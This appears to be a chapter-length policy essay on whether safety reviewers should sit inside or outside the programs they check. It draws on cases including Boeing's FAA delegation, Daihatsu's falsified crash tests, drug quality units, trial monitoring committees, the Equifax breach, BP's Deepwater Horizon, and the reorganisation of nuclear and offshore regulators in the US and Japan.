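Congress passed a law in 2020 that requires the FAA to approve each member of a company's unit and lets the agency penalise managers' interference with those members. The law also set up a panel of experts from NASA, the FAA, industry and trade unions to examine Boeing's arrangements. The panel reviewed more than 4,000 pages of company documents, conducted over 250 interviews and reported in February 2024 in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*.

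Boeing had already separated the administration of its FAA unit from the design engineers and the business units in 2021, and a year later it appointed an ombudsperson whom unit members could consult. The panel concluded that the restructuring had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation but had not removed them, particularly in decisions about salaries and the ranking of employees for furlough. Some unit members said that after they raised concerns, they were reassigned without having asked or their managers' behaviour changed.

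Some engineers had new supervisors only "on paper". They had little or no contact with these supervisors and still reported to their old ones. The written procedures also still described the old structure. Boeing involved an engineer's company supervisor, who had authority over the engineer's pay and career, in the yearly audit of the engineer's work for the FAA. When the panel asked for measurements showing whether the reforms worked, Boeing supplied none.

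Employees doubted that Boeing's confidential reporting system was anonymous and preferred to tell their managers about safety problems, but the company did not consistently record what the managers heard. Managers could also end up investigating reports from their own chain of command. Reporting to a trusted manager may get an employee a faster answer, but if the manager is the problem, there is no one else to handle the report.

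The panel's interviews with FAA staff also showed that Boeing had sometimes reached agreements with FAA managers that overruled both the FAA team overseeing the company and Boeing's own unit members, without consulting either group. A reorganisation inside Boeing could not prevent this. The panel recommended that FAA managers consult the oversight team before deciding a disputed point.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wanted representatives to take their worries freely to the FAA. The panel, however, found FAA staff asking unit members for information about suppliers, quality control and other matters outside their delegated duties, and told the agency to stop pressing them. The two positions are compatible if engineers may volunteer any concern but need not answer questions outside those duties. That distinction may be difficult to maintain, because colleagues will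 probably tell less to an engineer who is known to talk to the regulator about everything.

In a September 2024 statement on its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), the FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were addressed to Boeing alone. It renewed Boeing's authorisation for three years from June 2025. In September 2025, it resumed letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for some new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, with Boeing and FAA inspectors issuing them in alternate weeks. The FAA had taken over issuing the certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022.

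Earlier in the same month, the FAA proposed fines of about $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged that a Boeing employee outside the unit had pressed a unit member to sign off a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule, although the member had decided that the aircraft did not meet the standards. The allegation suggests that the pressure continued after the reorganisation. But the member had reached an unwelcome conclusion and the regulator found out about the pressure, neither of which happened with MCAS.

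### The case for delegation

The international review team counted 24 FAA engineers, 6 of them senior, in the office that oversaw Boeing, compared with about 1,500 company representatives. Even if the FAA could do the representatives' work with a tenth as many people, it would need 150 engineers, more than six times the number in that office. It would have to recruit many of them from the companies it regulates, and they would begin to lose touch with current designs once they left those companies.

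Expertise is at least as strong an argument for delegation as staff numbers. The people who asked about the single sensor and about repeated activation were Boeing employees with access to its engineers and test results. An outsider reading a certification plan might never have thought to ask either question. One FAA employee compared meetings with Boeing to bringing toy weapons to a knife fight. Aviation regulators around the world delegate for these reasons.

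Delegation is evidently compatible with very safe flying. It was common throughout the two decades before the MAX crashes, when deaths per 100 million passengers in American commercial aviation fell by 95 percent, and American airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018. But pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance crews also contributed to that record, and much of the improvement came before Boeing gained the power to appoint its own representatives. Regulators later grounded both the 787 and the 737 MAX, which Boeing developed under the new program. Two aircraft from one manufacturer are too few to condemn the program, and the House committee did not investigate how it worked at other companies.

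Unions representing FAA staff made a narrower objection in 2017, a month before the agency certified the MAX. They opposed a plan to move its engineers from early review of risky designs to audits after approval, when an unsafe feature would be harder to find and expensive to remove from aircraft already in service. They did not ask the FAA to do everything itself. This seems the better criticism, because it would leave routine findings to the people who know the product and assign the FAA's few engineers to the designs that a company has most to gain from describing favourably.

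### Crash tests at Daihatsu

Daihatsu, a Toyota subsidiary that makes small cars, had a simpler conflict of interest. The Japanese government approves each type of car based partly on tests the manufacturer performs. In April 2023, after an employee reported wrongdoing, Daihatsu admitted that it had modified the door linings of cars used in side-impact tests. It appointed an independent committee, which reported that December.

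The committee found 174 further irregularities across 25 kinds of test, affecting 64 models, including some that Daihatsu built for Toyota and other companies. The oldest dated from 1989, and they became more common after 2014. They took three forms:

- **False entries:** in 143 cases, staff put untrue information in test reports or applications. Some reported the result for one seat's headrest as the result for another.
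- **Altered test vehicles:** in 28 cases, staff modified or adjusted the car for the test. In some crash tests a timer set off the airbag, which on a car sold to the public would depend on a sensor.
- **Manipulated data:** in 3 cases, staff changed the measurements themselves.

The committee found no evidence that senior managers had ordered any of this, but it held them mainly responsible. Daihatsu had done well with cars it developed unusually quickly, and short schedules then became normal. Certification tests come near the end of development, so earlier delays used up the time for them while the launch date did not move. A failed crash test would have meant redesigning parts and building another prototype, so the testers felt the cars had to pass the first time. Staff told the committee there was little point in taking such problems to managers, who would only ask what the staff intended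 to do about them.

Daihatsu's testers had no separate organisation to turn to. The part of the company that developed a car's crash performance also carried out the official tests, and nobody outside it effectively checked the results before they went to the government. Boeing's representatives had at least a formal duty to the FAA, and some of them raised objections. At Daihatsu, the schedule pressure fell directly on the people producing the evidence, who could meet the deadline by making a false entry, without having to persuade anyone.

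Daihatsu stopped shipping all its cars while it and the transport ministry repeated tests. Most of the models then in production met the standards, though the ministry withdrew its approval from three small trucks. Many of the false reports had therefore concealed a shortage of time rather than a dangerous car. They still did harm, because nobody could tell which cars were safe without repeating the tests.

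In February 2024 Daihatsu told the ministry that it would separate the development of safety performance from certification testing, lengthen its standard development schedule by about 40 percent and have roughly seven times as many certification testers as in January 2023. Because Daihatsu changed the reporting line, schedule and staffing together, no later improvement could show which change mattered. Structure is unlikely to be the whole explanation for the irregular tests. In June 2024, after the ministry had told other manufacturers to examine their records, Toyota, Honda, Mazda, Suzuki and Yamaha also reported irregular certification tests.

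### The power to reject a batch of medicine

American drug manufacturers also check their own products, but a federal regulation, 21 CFR 211.22, requires each manufacturer to have a quality control unit with the authority to approve or reject ingredients, containers, labels and finished drugs. The unit can review production records to make sure that any errors were fully investigated. It also approves or rejects the procedures and specifications that affect a drug's identity, strength, quality and purity.

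If a batch of tablets dissolves too slowly, the head of production may blame the test, and may be right, but she cannot ship the batch until the quality unit accepts an explanation. The unit leaves a record that inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can read. It must also approve any relaxation of the specification. The unit therefore has the authority to stop a batch and much of the control over requirements that the Columbia board wanted for NASA's technical authority.

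The main weakness of this design is that the company still appoints and pays the unit, and the unit's veto gives no protection when the people who hold it want the product to ship. Able Laboratories, a generic drug maker in New Jersey, recalled its entire product line in 2005 after the FDA learned that its laboratory had been altering results so that failing drugs appeared to pass. Four former employees later pleaded guilty, including the executive in charge of quality control. FDA inspectors had visited the plant several times without discovering the fraud.

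Lesser failures are common. Year after year, FDA inspectors at drug plants find that the quality unit's responsibilities are not in writing or that staff do not follow them. This is one of the faults they record most often, partly because a missing procedure is easy to prove. These records are weak evidence of how many bad batches reached patients, but they suggest that many companies comply with the regulation more fully in their formal structure than in their daily work.

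### Results that the sponsor may not see

Clinical trials protect the people who check the data by controlling who sees the results. In a blinded trial, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is receiving the new drug. The sponsor, usually the company that hopes to sell the drug, should not see results for each treatment group until the trial ends. Because someone has to notice before then if the drug is killing people, many large trials have a data monitoring committee, a small group of outside doctors and statisticians who periodically examine the unblinded results. The committee can recommend that the trial continue, change or stop.

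The committee monitoring a clinical trial normally has no power to enforce its advice. The sponsor decides whether to follow it, and usually chooses and pays the committee's members. Yet a recommendation to stop is hard to resist, because the sponsor does not have the data it would need to argue. In December 2006 the committee monitoring Pfizer's trial of torcetrapib, a heart drug, reported 82 deaths among patients taking it and 51 in the comparison group. Pfizer ended the trial at once and abandoned the drug, despite having spent hundreds of millions of dollars on it.

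Secrecy also protects a trial from early results that look good by chance. A trial of the weight-loss drug Contrave was meant to establish whether it harmed the heart. After a quarter of the heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths that the trial was designed to record, patients on the drug had had 41 percent fewer of them. The sponsor, Orexigen, had shared these interim results widely within the company, and it made them public in a patent filing in March 2015. By the halfway point, the apparent reduction had shrunk to 12 percent, which chance could easily explain. The disclosure had by then compromised the trial, and those running it had decided to stop. The committee had kept the results confidential, but nothing in the arrangement prevented the sponsor from disclosing them.

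Members of a monitoring committee can also judge badly or have interests of their own. During a trial of the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, the committee saw 79 deaths or serious heart problems among about 4,000 patients taking the drug and 41 in a similar group taking an older one. It let the trial continue, and there was a scientific case for this, since the older drug might have been protecting the heart rather than Vioxx harming it. But the committee's chairman and his wife owned shares in the manufacturer, Merck, and he later agreed to work for it as a consultant. Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004 because of its risk to the heart.

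A trial's monitoring committee has a stronger position if someone besides the sponsor will listen to it. In March 2021 AstraZeneca announced that its Covid-19 vaccine was 79 percent effective in an American trial. The monitoring committee, which a government institute had convened, told both the company and the institute that the announcement appeared to rely on outdated data. The institute made the concern public within a day, and AstraZeneca published a revised figure of 76 percent that week. The difference was small, but AstraZeneca could not keep the objection private because the committee had also told the institute.

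### Where the protected designs differ

The same six questions that an outsider can ask about the weather satellite's reviewers also apply here.

| Question | Boeing's representatives on the 737 MAX | Daihatsu's crash testers | Drug quality unit | Data monitoring committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and dismisses them? | Boeing, though the FAA could withdraw their status | Daihatsu | The manufacturer | Usually the sponsor |
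| Who pays? | Boeing | Daihatsu | The manufacturer | Usually the sponsor |
| Who receives the findings? | Boeing's managers, who chose what else to tell the FAA | The department that developed the car | The company, in records open to FDA inspectors | The sponsor, as advice without the data |
| What may they see? | Designs and test results | The test cars and results | Production records and samples | Results for each treatment group |
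| Who can stop the product? | A representative could refuse to find that a design complied | Managers | The quality unit, batch by batch | The sponsor |
| Who settles a disagreement? | Boeing's managers, or the FAA's | Managers | The quality unit, on whether a batch may ship | The sponsor, unless a regulator intervenes |

Appointment and pay are nearly the same in all four columns, so the fact that checkers worked for the organisation under test cannot by itself explain why the checks at Boeing and Daihatsu failed. It does help explain the fraud at Able Laboratories, where the staff who held a legal veto shared their employer's interest in selling the drugs.

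The quality unit differs mainly in the last two rows. Production managers need its consent and cannot get it by rewriting the specification. The monitoring committee has almost no formal power, but it has information that the sponsor lacks. Safety staff usually have the opposite problem. The shuttle's safety officers depended on the program for their analysis, and Boeing's managers knew what their representatives had found and how much of it had reached the FAA.

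Both protected designs suit questions that someone can define in advance and ask repeatedly, such as whether a batch meets its specification or whether more patients are dying in one group. Daihatsu's crash tests were of this kind, so a separate testing office with the power to refuse a result and time to repeat the test could have worked much as a quality unit does. But when Boeing's employees were choosing how to describe MCAS, no one had settled which questions the FAA would ask about it. A veto over compliance would not have helped the representative at that meeting, because no rule had yet been broken. The FAA would have needed its own engineers to examine the design early enough to decide for themselves whether it was new.

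## What is lost when specialists sit apart from the work

An engineer has to spend time with designers to judge early whether their design is new, as the FAA needed someone to do with MCAS. Defenders of consolidated authority build on this point, arguing that reviewers outside a program join too late, know too little about the current product and never win the trust of the people making it. They conclude that reviewers should move inside the program and report to its head. OpenAI has used a version of this argument for its own safety teams.

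All three complaints are about where reviewers work. They justify making reviewers report to the program head only if reviewers cannot get close to the work otherwise.

### Joining late, knowing less and being unwelcome

If the tester had found the sticking valve while the designers were still choosing one, they could have picked another. Seven days before launch, replacing it means a long and costly delay. The NASA paper *Error Cost Escalation Through the Project Life Cycle* (2004) estimates that correcting a mistaken requirement during integration and testing costs 21 to 78 times as much as correcting it when it is first written. But *Are delayed issues harder to resolve?* (Menzies and colleagues, 2017) examined 171 software projects and found that fixing problems later did not consistently take more effort. Software is usually easier to change late than a valve inside a finished satellite,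 so the complaint about lateness is probably stronger for hardware.

An agency can decide when a reviewer joins a program separately from whom he reports to. For example, it can require every program to admit an outside tester to its first design meeting. Belonging to the program doesn't guarantee an early start either. Daihatsu's crash testers worked in the department that developed the cars, yet they tested at the end, when the schedule left no time to deal with a failure. Early involvement also has a drawback under any reporting line, because a reviewer who helped choose a part will later be checking his own advice.

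The complaint that separate reviewers know too little about the work has better support. Boeing's own employees asked about the 737 MAX's reliance on a single sensor, and the shuttle's safety staff could not argue with engineers who had all the analysis. Access to files and test data would reduce this disadvantage, but files leave a lot out. Someone who works beside the test rig knows that a technician repaired it last week and which designer was unhappy with the valve from the start. But insiders also know the accepted explanations for past oddities. Shuttle engineers had grown used to foam strikes, and a newcomer might have asked sooner why the requirements forbade them.

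It is harder to establish whether colleagues shut independent reviewers out. The IIA's *Natural Allies* reports a 2025 survey in which 75 percent of 392 respondents called the relationship between internal audit and information security effective or very effective, and only 5 percent called it ineffective or worse. Internal auditors are the most independent reviewers in most companies, so this counts somewhat against the idea that independence isolates reviewers. But the respondents were rating their own relationships, and security specialists also check other people's work. Engineers trying to meet a launch date might have rated their relationship with auditors lower.

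Engineers may also keep a reviewer at a distance because he can delay their work. If he is moved under the program head, they could welcome him more partly because he has lost that power. Better relations would then be weak evidence that the review had improved.

### The Equifax breach

The best-known case for integration comes from computer security. In September 2017 Equifax, an American credit reporting company, announced that attackers had stolen personal data, and the theft was later found to affect 148 million people. The House Oversight Committee's *The Equifax Data Breach* (2018), written by the committee's Republican staff, examined how the company had organised its security.

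At Equifax, the chief information officer, David Webb, ran information technology (IT) and reported to the chief executive, while the chief security officer, Susan Mauldin, reported to the chief legal officer. Security had once been part of IT, but Equifax moved it to the legal department after earlier heads of the two functions fell out. Mauldin's staff were therefore independent of the people they checked, which is what critics of consolidation usually want. But they had less access to senior leadership, because Mauldin reported to the chief executive only through the chief legal officer and was not a regular member of the senior leadership team.

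The warning about the software travelled quickly at first:

- **7 March 2017:** the developers of Apache Struts, free software for building websites, disclosed a serious flaw and published a fix.
- **8 March:** a government cybersecurity team alerted Equifax.
- **9 March:** Equifax's security staff emailed more than 400 employees and told anyone responsible for Struts to install the fix within 48 hours.
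- **15 March:** security staff scanned the company's systems for the flaw and did not find it.
- **13 May:** attackers used the flaw to enter a website where consumers disputed errors in their credit records.

The website did run Struts. A Senate subcommittee's staff reported in March 2019 that the developer who knew this was not on the mailing list. His manager was, but did not forward the email. Under Equifax's policy, each system's "owner" was responsible for installing fixes, but the company had not made clear who owned the disputes website. Equifax later dismissed a senior IT manager, Graeme Payne, for not forwarding the email. Payne told the House committee that he had been one of several hundred recipients and that nobody had asked him to forward it.

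Security's warning reached IT within two days of the flaw's disclosure but stopped there, between a manager and a developer in the same chain of command. Putting Mauldin under Webb would not have gotten the email to the developer. The separation of security from IT did more harm afterwards, because the security staff could tell IT to install a fix but had no authority to make anyone do it. Without a complete list of the company's software, they also could not tell whether silence meant the fix had been installed.

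The attackers then had 76 days inside the network. Equifax owned a device meant to inspect encrypted traffic from the disputes website, but the digital certificate it needed had expired 19 months before. When employees installed a new one on 29 July, they noticed suspicious traffic almost at once. Equifax had let more than 300 certificates expire, 79 of them for monitoring parts of the network critical to its business.

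The House committee's staff judged the breach entirely preventable. They blamed unclear lines of authority for a gap between writing security policy and carrying it out, and gave the expired certificates as an example. They also blamed years of rapid growth, which had left Equifax with a complicated mix of old systems. A commentary from SANS, a security training organisation, goes further and calls the security chief's position outside IT the ultimate reason for the breach. The path of the email does not support such a simple explanation. *Applying the Lessons from the Equifax Cybersecurity Incident* reconstructs the attack and the company's system of controls, and counts 19 systemic failures. Democrats on the investigating committees issued a separate staff report that called for stronger laws, so even the majority's proposed remedy was disputed.

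Rather than returning security to IT, Equifax had the security chief it hired in 2018 report directly to the chief executive. This kept the function independent and removed the lawyer from the reporting chain.

### Whether a security chief's reporting line affects breaches

Equifax's old arrangement was unusual. Material-Incidents, a newsletter that read American companies' annual reports, found that nearly 40 percent of chief information security officers reported to the chief information officer. According to Fortune (2024), one in five reported to the chief executive. The objection to having security report to the chief information officer resembles the objection to having testers report to a program head, because the chief information officer has a budget and delivery dates that security work can upset. When the retailer Target announced in 2014 that its new security chief would report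 to the chief information officer, security specialists disagreed publicly about whether that would weaken him. One of them, John Pescatore, saw no correlation between this reporting line and a company's security.

There is little systematic evidence on this question. The closest study, *Centralized IT Decision Making and Cybersecurity Breaches* (Liu, Huang and Lucas, 2020), covers a different choice, how far an institution centralises its IT decisions. It followed 504 American universities and colleges for four years. Those that made IT decisions centrally had fewer breaches, and the difference was larger where an institution ran many different kinds of system. This fits one part of the Equifax story, because a central office is more likely to know what software everyone is running. It is limited evidence about Mauldin's position, since a university can centralise its IT and still have the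 security chief report to someone else.

An earlier version, *IT Centralization, Security Outsourcing, and Cybersecurity Breaches* (2017), reports that institutions that hired an outside firm to handle security were less likely to suffer a breach, after a correction for the kinds of institution that choose to do so. This is awkward for the integration argument, because outside contractors sit further from the work than any employee. But they may also be better at security, and no statistical correction can fully separate the effect of their distance from the effect of their skill.

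Every such study counts only the breaches that somebody noticed and disclosed. Suppose two companies each suffer ten intrusions, and one detects and reports eight while the other reports three. The first has the better security staff but looks nearly three times as bad. This problem affects *Do the Roles of the CEO and CFO Differ*, by Haislip, Lim and Pinsker, which covers large listed American companies between 2005 and 2013. Companies reported more breaches if their chief executive had IT expertise or their board had a technology committee, which the researchers interpret as better detection. Companies reported fewer if their finance chief had IT expertise, which they interpret as better prevention. Either interpretation may be right, but a count of reported breaches cannot confirm both because it doesn't separate detection from prevention.

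Companies also choose their reporting lines for reasons connected with risk. Karanja (2017), in *The Chief Information Security Officer*, looked at firms that hired a security chief between 2010 and 2014. People hired into new posts tended to report to the chief executive, while replacements tended to report to the chief information officer. A firm may well create a new post because it has just been attacked, so a careless comparison would suggest that reporting to the chief executive makes breaches more likely.

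The kind of size threshold that would help researchers study banks' risk officers exists for security chiefs. The consultancy Protiviti (2021) describes a 2014 rule from the American bank regulator, covering banks with at least $50 billion in assets, that led banks to move their security chiefs out from under the information chief. But few banks are close to that size and serious breaches are rare, so comparing banks on either side of the threshold might show no difference even if the reporting line mattered.

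### BP before and after Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010 oil and gas burst from BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and set fire to the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, killing 11 people. Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist at the Australian National University, had already written about the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15. He thought BP's structure had contributed to both.

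BP ran its sites and regions as nearly separate businesses. Each leader was responsible for production, cost and safety, and the engineers answered to that leader. *How do organizational structures impact operational safety?*, by Monteiro, Hopkins and Frutuoso e Melo, explains why this affected engineering decisions. When an engineer proposed a safer method, the manager directly above him weighed it against output and cost. No senior engineer examined the proposal first, so a manager could dismiss good advice without defending his reasons to anyone who understood it. Head office had a small technical staff that issued guidelines but did not check how sites applied them. Engineers Ireland notes that BP controlled financial performance centrally but left the sites to manage the risk of major accidents.

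BP put a single executive in charge of each business unit. Its engineers had all the promised benefits of integration, since they joined early, knew their wells and belonged to the team, but they still lost arguments.

Four days before the blowout, the leader of an engineering team had 15 extra centralizers flown to the rig because computer modeling suggested that the six on board were too few. Centralizers hold the steel casing in the middle of the hole so that cement can flow evenly around it. John Guide, who oversaw the rig's operations, objected that installing them would take ten hours and doubted that they were the right kind. The team leader gave way. It is unclear whether more centralizers would have prevented the blowout.

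This episode does not fit Hopkins's account perfectly, because BP had just begun to separate engineering from operations in the group drilling the well. The change seems to have confused people. On 17 April Guide complained to his own superior about constant late changes and asked, "What is my authority?" A company that moves its specialists out of the line of command during a difficult job may see the drawbacks of the new structure before it gains any protection.

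After the disaster, BP created a central Safety and Operational Risk function whose head reported to the chief executive. The function placed its specialists inside the operating units and gave them defined rights to intervene in technical work. *Why 'safety cultures' don't work* (Hopkins, 2014) argues more generally that campaigns to change front-line workers' attitudes will not prevent catastrophes. Hopkins wants companies to identify the warning events that precede major accidents and to have their leaders insist on reducing them.

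According to its annual reports, BP had 74 leaks or other accidental releases of the most serious kind in 2011, 43 in 2012 and 20 in 2013. But BP also sold many oilfields and two large American refineries, including Texas City, and releases at those sites no longer counted toward its total. It had also just suffered the worst accident in its history, which would make most managers more careful under any structure. Nobody can tell from these totals how much of the fall came from the new function.

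A commentary published by Harvard's Belfer Center complained that the presidential commission on the spill had never examined BP's organisation as a whole or what its board and senior managers had done. Hopkins's interpretation therefore rests mostly on his own study of two accidents at BP. It is persuasive about how engineers' advice got lost, but he did not compare BP with equally decentralised oil companies that had no such accident.

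### Working in the program and reporting outside it

BP's later design separates where specialists work from whom they report to, two things that the integration argument joins. On the weather satellite, the tester would have a desk in the program's laboratory, attend its meetings and run the tests its engineers needed that week. The head of testing, outside the program, would hire him, set his goals, write his appraisal and decide his next job. If he and the program head disagreed about the valve, he would not need her permission to take the matter to the head of testing.

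On an organisation chart, a solid line connects a person to the superior who commands them, and a dotted line connects them to one they only serve or inform. Much depends on which line is solid. Monteiro and colleagues spent part of 2016 and 2017 at an unnamed oil and gas company where each operating unit's safety manager had a solid line to the unit's leader and a dotted line to the safety department at head office. The company had reorganised its personnel departments at about the same time, but there it gave head office the solid line, mainly to standardise procedures and save money.

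Two of the company's units each had a pump out of service in a system that protected the plant. The first unit normally had two pumps and needed one working, while the second had three and needed two. The first unit treated the loss of its spare as a change in risk and paid for a temporary backup. The second filled in a form, decided that nothing had changed because two pumps still met the demand, and kept operating for almost two months until the regulator shut it down.

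Monteiro and colleagues did not calculate the risks, but a specialist might have pointed them out using simple arithmetic. Assume that each pump has a 5 percent chance of failing when needed, independently of the others. With all its pumps, the second unit's system would fall short 0.7 percent of the time. With two pumps left and both needed, it would fall short 9.8 percent of the time, about thirteen times as often. The first unit's system, with a single pump, would fall short 5 percent of the time, so the second unit, whose staff saw no problem, would have had roughly twice the risk. Head office employed people who could have made this calculation, but nobody had to consult them.

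The same company let its units excuse themselves from technical standards. Senior engineers at head office wrote the standards, but each oilfield's manager approved exceptions for that field. In one case, the standard required equipment to burn off the gas released by an operation, but staff analysed the risk of running the operation without burning it off. Monteiro and colleagues connect the decision to an accident that severely injured two operators. The shuttle program had granted its own waivers in much the same way.

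A tester who formally reports to a specialist department can still have divided loyalties. He will see the program head every day and the head of testing perhaps once a month. Monteiro and colleagues point out that people work for approval and recognition as well as pay, and the program's engineers can give or withhold that approval and recognition. After three years beside them, he may want the launch as much as they do. The agency could move him to another project every few years, but then it would lose some of the knowledge that justified placing him with the program. The formal reporting relationship can also weaken, as it did for the Boeing engineers who hardly ever met the supervisors on their new organization charts.

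Giving safety experts two superiors can also confuse other staff. At the oil company, staff who disliked one expert's advice sometimes asked another in a different department. The experts began meeting informally to make sure they gave the same answer. That protected safety in the circumstances, but it also meant that a second opinion was no longer independent of the first.

Decisions also take longer, because a dispute may have to wait for two busy superiors and then for the person above them both. A large organisation can send its leaders more questions than they have time to consider. If work continues while a dispute is pending, the program head benefits from every delay, and the satellite may be in orbit before anyone rules on the valve. But if work stops, the tester can delay the program by weeks with a weak objection. An agency could reasonably stop work only for disputes about a written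 safety requirement, give each level two or three days to decide, and leave all other disputes to the program head.

Specialists also acquire a new conflict of interest once they have the power to intervene. A tester who has told the designers how to fix a valve will find it harder to fail the repaired version. The agency can have one specialist advise the program and another approve the result, if it can afford both and the approver does not simply rely on the adviser's report. In a field with few qualified people, the program may also need the second specialist.

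## Regulators with one head, several heads or two missions

The tester with the sticking valve finds it hard to object because his superior also wants the launch. A government can put a whole safety agency in much the same position by telling it to both promote and regulate an industry. Reformers often confuse this problem with the question of whether one person or several should run the agency. The table separates the two.

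| | Safety is the main mission | The same body also promotes or develops the industry |
|---|---|---|
| **One head** | US offshore safety bureau, 2011–2026 | US offshore agency, 1982–2010, and its 2026 successor; Japan's trade ministry, through its nuclear safety agency, 2001–2012 |
| **Several heads** | US Nuclear Regulatory Commission since 1975; Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority since 2012 | US Atomic Energy Commission, 1954–1975 |

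The Atomic Energy Commission had five heads and a serious conflict between its missions, so having several heads does not cure that conflict.

### Why Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission

A 1954 law opened nuclear power to private companies and required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both to encourage the new industry and to keep it safe. The AEC already ran the government's reactor research and nuclear weapons work. That work took up most of the commissioners' time and budget, according to *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1980), a review by GAO, Congress's auditor.

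The AEC tried to solve the problem internally. It set up a separate regulatory organisation in 1957, made it a directorate in 1961, moved its director to a different Maryland town from AEC headquarters in 1963 and gave it its own operating budget from 1971. Licensing boards took over many decisions about individual plants. The regulators had their own chain of command, but the five commissioners at the top were still responsible for both missions.

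The regulators also had no safety research of their own. They had to decide whether a reactor's emergency cooling would work if a large pipe broke, but the AEC's development division controlled the experiments. Its head, Milton Shaw, gave priority to a new type of reactor. After small-scale tests in Idaho went badly, engineers from the AEC's laboratories testified at public hearings in 1972 that they doubted the official assumptions about cooling. The AEC took safety research away from Shaw's division the following year, and he resigned. The space shuttle's safety staff later had a similar weakness.

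By then the AEC itself wanted its development and regulatory work legally separated. The 1973 oil crisis gave politicians another reason to act, because they wanted one agency to develop every kind of energy. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the AEC and gave its development work to a new energy agency, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. Regulation went to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in January 1975 with five commissioners and its own research office.

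Five years later GAO called the NRC's performance "slow, indecisive, and cautious". It found that the NRC had kept many of the AEC's policies and procedures. The NRC still relied heavily on companies to find their own defects, so it could not independently ensure that they built their plants properly. It also sometimes reduced fines or replaced them with milder penalties. One commissioner told investigators that the agency was still "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry".

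These are auditors' judgements, and nobody can know how the AEC would have regulated the same plants in the same years. But the judgements count against the idea that removing the promotional mission is enough to make a regulator demanding. Much of the staff and most of the working methods stayed the same after Congress changed the law and the agency's name.

### Japan's second check

Japan tried to offset a conflict of missions by adding another regulator. From 2001 its Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. Officials moved between the agency and the rest of the ministry. A separate five-member Nuclear Safety Commission, under the Cabinet Office, double-checked the agency's review of each reactor design and wrote the guidelines that both bodies used.

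Under one of those guidelines, from 1990, designers did not have to plan for a long loss of electrical power, on the grounds that the power lines or backup generators would soon be repaired. When the Nuclear Safety Commission reconsidered the guideline in the early 1990s, it asked power companies to help write the reasons for leaving it unchanged.

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the power lines to the Fukushima Daiichi plant. A tsunami then flooded most of its backup generators, and three reactors melted down. An investigation for Japan's parliament concluded in 2012 that the regulators and the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power, had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cause a total loss of power. The investigators blamed the accident on collusion between government, regulators and the company.

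The double check failed partly because both bodies made the same error. The second body had a different superior, but on this question it took its reasoning from the companies that both were supposed to regulate. The arrangement also made it unclear which body was responsible for what, as defenders of consolidated authority would expect. In 2007, International Atomic Energy Agency reviewers had advised Japan to clarify how the two bodies divided their roles, especially in writing safety guides.

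In September 2012 Japan replaced both with a single Nuclear Regulation Authority, attached to the environment ministry. The prime minister appoints its five members with parliament's consent. Many of its staff came from the old safety agency, and the law restricts staff from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power. Japan brought its regulators together while moving them away from the promoters, much as a company might move its testers into one office outside the programs they test.

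The new authority has been stricter in some ways that an outsider can check. Its 2013 standards require both existing and new reactors to prepare for a long power loss. In November 2024 it refused a restart for the first time, because the owner of the Tsuruga 2 reactor could not rule out an active fault beneath it. But Japan changed its regulator, its standards and its tolerance for risk at the same time, after a disaster that would have made almost any regulator more cautious. These examples therefore don't show how much the authority's structure contributed to its strictness.

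The Japanese government wanted the trade ministry to control how long reactors may run. In February 2023, the five-member Nuclear Regulation Authority approved the related changes to its own rules by four votes to one. Akira Ishiwatari, a geologist, voted against them and said that neither new scientific findings nor safety had prompted the change. If a single administrator had led the authority, the public might never have learned that a senior regulator disagreed. The ministry gained control over operating periods despite his dissent.

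### The offshore regulator and Deepwater Horizon

The US Interior Department created the Minerals Management Service (MMS) in 1982. The agency leased areas of seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the revenue and enforced safety rules on the rigs. A month after the Deepwater Horizon blowout in 2010, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the department to break up the agency. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011) quotes him explaining that the MMS had "three distinct and conflicting missions".

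Critics had many examples of weak regulation by the MMS. The Denver Post's *Tracking down Minerals Management Service’s dysfunctional history of drilling oversight* (2010) reported that the agency accepted a BP spill response plan that listed walruses among the Gulf of Mexico's marine mammals and did not discuss how to stop a deepwater blowout. The MMS also required no changes after a consultant warned that the device meant to seal a well in an emergency might not work in deep water. Danielle Brian, who led the watchdog group POGO, told Congress that the agency largely saw itself as the industry's partner and had given a safety award to the owner of the Deepwater Horizon (Brian, in *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian*).

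Three bodies eventually replaced the MMS: the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management for leasing, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement for safety, and a separate office for revenue.

In *Structured to Fail* (2017), Christopher Carrigan, a public policy professor at George Washington University, disputes the reasoning behind this reform. He examined the common claim that competing missions had ruined the regulators involved in the Gulf spill, the financial crisis and Fukushima. He compared agencies statistically, studied the MMS in depth and built a formal model. He concludes that combining regulation with other work can sometimes be better than separating the two.

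Part of his case rests on how the MMS worked from day to day. Revenue collection and drilling oversight were separate programs, with staff mostly in different cities. The MMS's most notorious scandal, in which employees took gifts, drugs and sexual favours from industry contacts, happened in the revenue program near Denver. If the two groups seldom dealt with each other, revenue collection is unlikely to have led a drilling engineer in Louisiana to approve a bad well.

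Carrigan also argues that the MMS was doing roughly what elected politicians wanted. Congress and presidents of both parties had encouraged more drilling in deep water. *Why Agencies Fail*, a commentary hosted by Middlebury College, similarly argues that the MMS was doing what members of Congress from the Gulf region expected when it approved permits quickly. On this account, a separate safety bureau would have faced the same politicians, who could have put pressure on it through its budget and appointments.

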